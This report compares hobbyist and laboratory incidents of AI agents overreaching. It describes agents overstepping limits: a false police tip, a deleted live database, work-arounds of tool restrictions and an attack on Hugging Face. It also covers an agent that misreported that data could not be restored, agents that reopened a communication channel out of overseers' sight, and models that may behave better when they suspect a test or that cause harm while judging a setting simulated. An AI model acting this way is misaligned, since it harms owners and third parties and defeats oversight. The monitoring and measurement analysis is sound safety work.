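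The police site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The people who left this gap in the instructions knew far more about models than most hobbyists do.

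A small model made this mistake, so it doesn't require great capability. A stronger model might have recognised that a false statement to the police is destructive.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of case. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on one of its own tools. The company judges these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents, with minimal effects on the outside world. It attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That description would also fit Bird's agent, which booked classes months ahead.

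Other developers' agents also work around restrictions. IST describes an internal OpenAI model that was explicitly told to post its results only to Slack but spent about an hour looking for a way to publish them on GitHub as well. *Door's locked try the window* tested three leading programming agents on tasks that required changing a protected file, and found that they frequently got around the protection. It also quotes OpenAI's description of its own programming agents as sometimes "overly eager to work around restrictions in pursuit of a user-specified goal".

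Customers have lost data to commercial agents too. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, described on X how Replit's programming agent had deleted a live database during a change freeze he had ordered. The agent also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. The case resembles the deletion at PocketOS. It also resembles Yue's, in that the agent deleted data en masse despite a clear restriction, though Lemkin discovered the damage only afterwards.

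Replit is a professional product, so its case is evidence against blaming hobbyist software for this kind of deletion. But the repair was ordinary engineering, and it works even if no one discovers why the agent ignored the freeze.

### How well the cases match

| Failure among hobbyists | Counterpart among professionals | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed machines and leaked credentials | Contractors left test environments connected to the internet, and a security company's scanner leaked its credentials | The open connections let agents out, while open gateways let strangers in |
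| Malicious skills | Fifteen systems installed a harmful package within about an hour | An AI agent wrote the package, and it attacked computers without having to persuade a model |
| Prompt injection | An OpenAI agent dropped its objections after a message from another agent | The sender was not an outside attacker |
| Runaway actions | The false police tip, the message OpenAI's model wanted to publish, Replit's deleted database | A close match, though some of these tasks were artificial |
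| Failures of supervision | Weeks or months passed before anyone noticed some of the incidents | Often nobody was watching at all, so approval fatigue played no part |
| Trouble between agents | OpenAI's agents shared access and divided up the work | They were mostly copies of one model working on similar exercises |

The security company's scanner suggests that professionals don't always avoid bad skills. Its job was to install new packages and check them for malware. Anthropic believes it lost its credentials because it treated packages from this source as safe to install. In the British case, a member of the public was suspicious of the agent's code and opened it in an isolated environment, a precaution most hobbyists skip.

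OpenAI's case also shows an agent acting on another agent's harmful instruction, which Moltbook could not show. *Agents of Chaos* reports that one agent passed on harmful instructions, but not that a second agent obeyed them. At OpenAI, an agent hesitated because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, and then another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. When OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents had used to exchange messages, the agents found another way to communicate within days.

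The "puppetry" explanation for Moltbook doesn't apply here, because no human owner was prompting these agents to perform for an audience. Some of the agents called the attack unethical and left. One suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, raised the ethics of this with the others, and got a reply rejecting the idea. Agents seem able to spread restraint to each other as well as bad ideas, but one incident at a single company isn't enough to show which is more common.

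### Newer Claude models

Overreach does not seem to simply grow with capability, since Anthropic's tests don't show each generation of models doing worse than the last. The table compares older and newer models on three of these tests. The first row comes from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, and applies to tests that supplied the beginning of the model's output. The second comes from Anthropic's September assessment, and the third from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

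| Test | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in Claude Code | Opus 4.6: 40% to 48% | Mythos Preview: 18% to 25% |
| Severely harmful action in a copy of Mythos 5's incident | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Use of outside credentials or files in a deliberately weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

These rows measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. Mythos 5, released after Mythos Preview, did worse than the other models Anthropic compared it with on several tests of this behavior. A single release can evidently undo some of the progress, so an owner who updates to the newest model can't assume that it oversteps less. Even so, a fall from 39% to about 3% is very large, and it happened while the models were becoming more capable.

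Training may explain part of it. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This fits Hobbhahn's view that the problem is hard to get rid of, provided that view allows for it being possible.

The doubt about the newest figures is that Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models do. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never oversteps when it suspects a test and otherwise oversteps as often as Mythos 5. If it suspects a test in a share s of scenarios, its measured rate is

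39% × (1 − s)

To bring this down to 3.1%, s has to be about 92%. That would be implausibly high for most models. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a different test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suspicion could therefore account for the whole fall, though it probably doesn't. A model can suspect a test without acting on that suspicion, and Mythos 5 must have had suspicions too. Still, these figures don't show how much of the improvement would remain in a real mailbox. Järviniemi and colleagues have the same difficulty with Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their trials. They think its awareness of a possible alignment test may be part of the reason.

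A model that thinks its conduct is being tested tends to hold back, but one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may continue because it believes no real person will be harmed. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after describing their surroundings as simulated, which they were. A model might mistakenly reach the same conclusion while using a real owner's accounts. UK AISI notes that some models have described themselves as being in a simulation even in ordinary use.

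### How long it took to notice

Ciaran Martin, who set up Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the laboratory incidents as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and UK AISI did so deliberately. He told Scientific American that the incidents all involved a lack of monitoring, and that "you just don't test without monitoring."

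| Incident | Began | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 10 July | 19 July, by OpenAI | 9 days |
| The earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | About 7 months |
| The false police tip | 18 July | 7 October, by the police | 81 days |

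The last figure is the time until Anthropic told the police, and Anthropic may have known earlier. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. As early as late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled July's security problems didn't understand what this meant.

UK AISI stopped every run within about an hour of noticing the problem. Most of the delay came before it noticed, as it did for the hobbyist who slept through a retry loop. Professional staff were much better than hobbyists at stopping agents, but without a purpose-built monitor they were not obviously better at noticing problems.

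The laboratories have since put more automatic checks in place. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before they are carried out, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI calculates that if its existing monitors of models' written reasoning had been running, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

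An agent's reasoning can mislead monitors of this kind. A similar monitor that Anthropic tried on the old transcripts missed Mythos 5's case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Auto mode's final check avoids this problem because it does not receive the agent's explanations. An OpenClaw owner could copy that design fairly easily by giving a second model only the proposed actions and the owner's requests.

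### Institutions and OpenClaw

Organisations have also had to decide whether to allow OpenClaw itself. China restricted its use in state bodies, and Microsoft chose to try it internally.

Both approaches are reasonable, but neither is evidence that the hobbyist failures do or don't happen in offices. A ban reflects what officials fear an agent could reach on a government computer, and it prevents the incidents that would show whether they were right. A trial inside a company with a large security staff could be much more informative, because the company can keep complete logs and knows how many tasks its agents performed. If Microsoft published how many tasks its trials included and in how many of them an agent overstepped, readers could calculate a failure rate. They can't do that with the reports on X and Reddit, which don't include the total number of tasks.

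A company that allows agents also has to decide who is responsible for what they do. Martin is wary of passing new laws after every incident but sees no alternative to a system of accountability, since people create agents and give them their tasks. Scott Shambaugh could not hold anyone accountable until Rathbun's owner came forward.

### Finding out whether the lessons transfer

The laboratory cases mostly involve attack exercises without the usual safeguards, while the hobbyist cases mostly involve errands without a security team. A fair comparison would give the same models the same errands in several set-ups. Researchers could use Aikido's imitation booking site, a copy of a crowded inbox and a web form that the agent should not submit. They would run each model in a standard OpenClaw installation, in a company's framework with its normal protections, and in that framework with the protections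 off.

OpenAI's 100-fold difference suggests that the choice of set-up could matter more than the choice of model. If overreach almost disappears in the protected company framework, hobbyists mainly need better software, and a company that deploys agents properly has less to learn from hobbyists' experience. If overreach falls but remains common enough to matter in all the set-ups, that experience applies to companies too. One reason to want the answer soon is that people increasingly give models long tasks that nobody supervises (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

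Companies could also publish rates from everyday work. The unofficial notes on Mythos Preview report that, in Anthropic's automatic monitoring, the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. Even at a rate just under that, an agent that produces 500 outputs a day could do so about once every 20 days. A rate per task, with a note of how much harm each case did, would be easier to interpret. If a company carefully checked 3,000 ordinary tasks and found no overreach, the true rate would probably be below one in a thousand.

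Figures from real work would also help show whether models behave better when they suspect a test. Researchers could take tasks that agents had performed for real users, with the users' consent, and replay them in a simulation alongside newly written tests. If a model oversteps more often in the replays and mentions being tested less often, then the written tests understate how often it oversteps. If it oversteps equally rarely in both, that would justify some of the trust owners already place in it.
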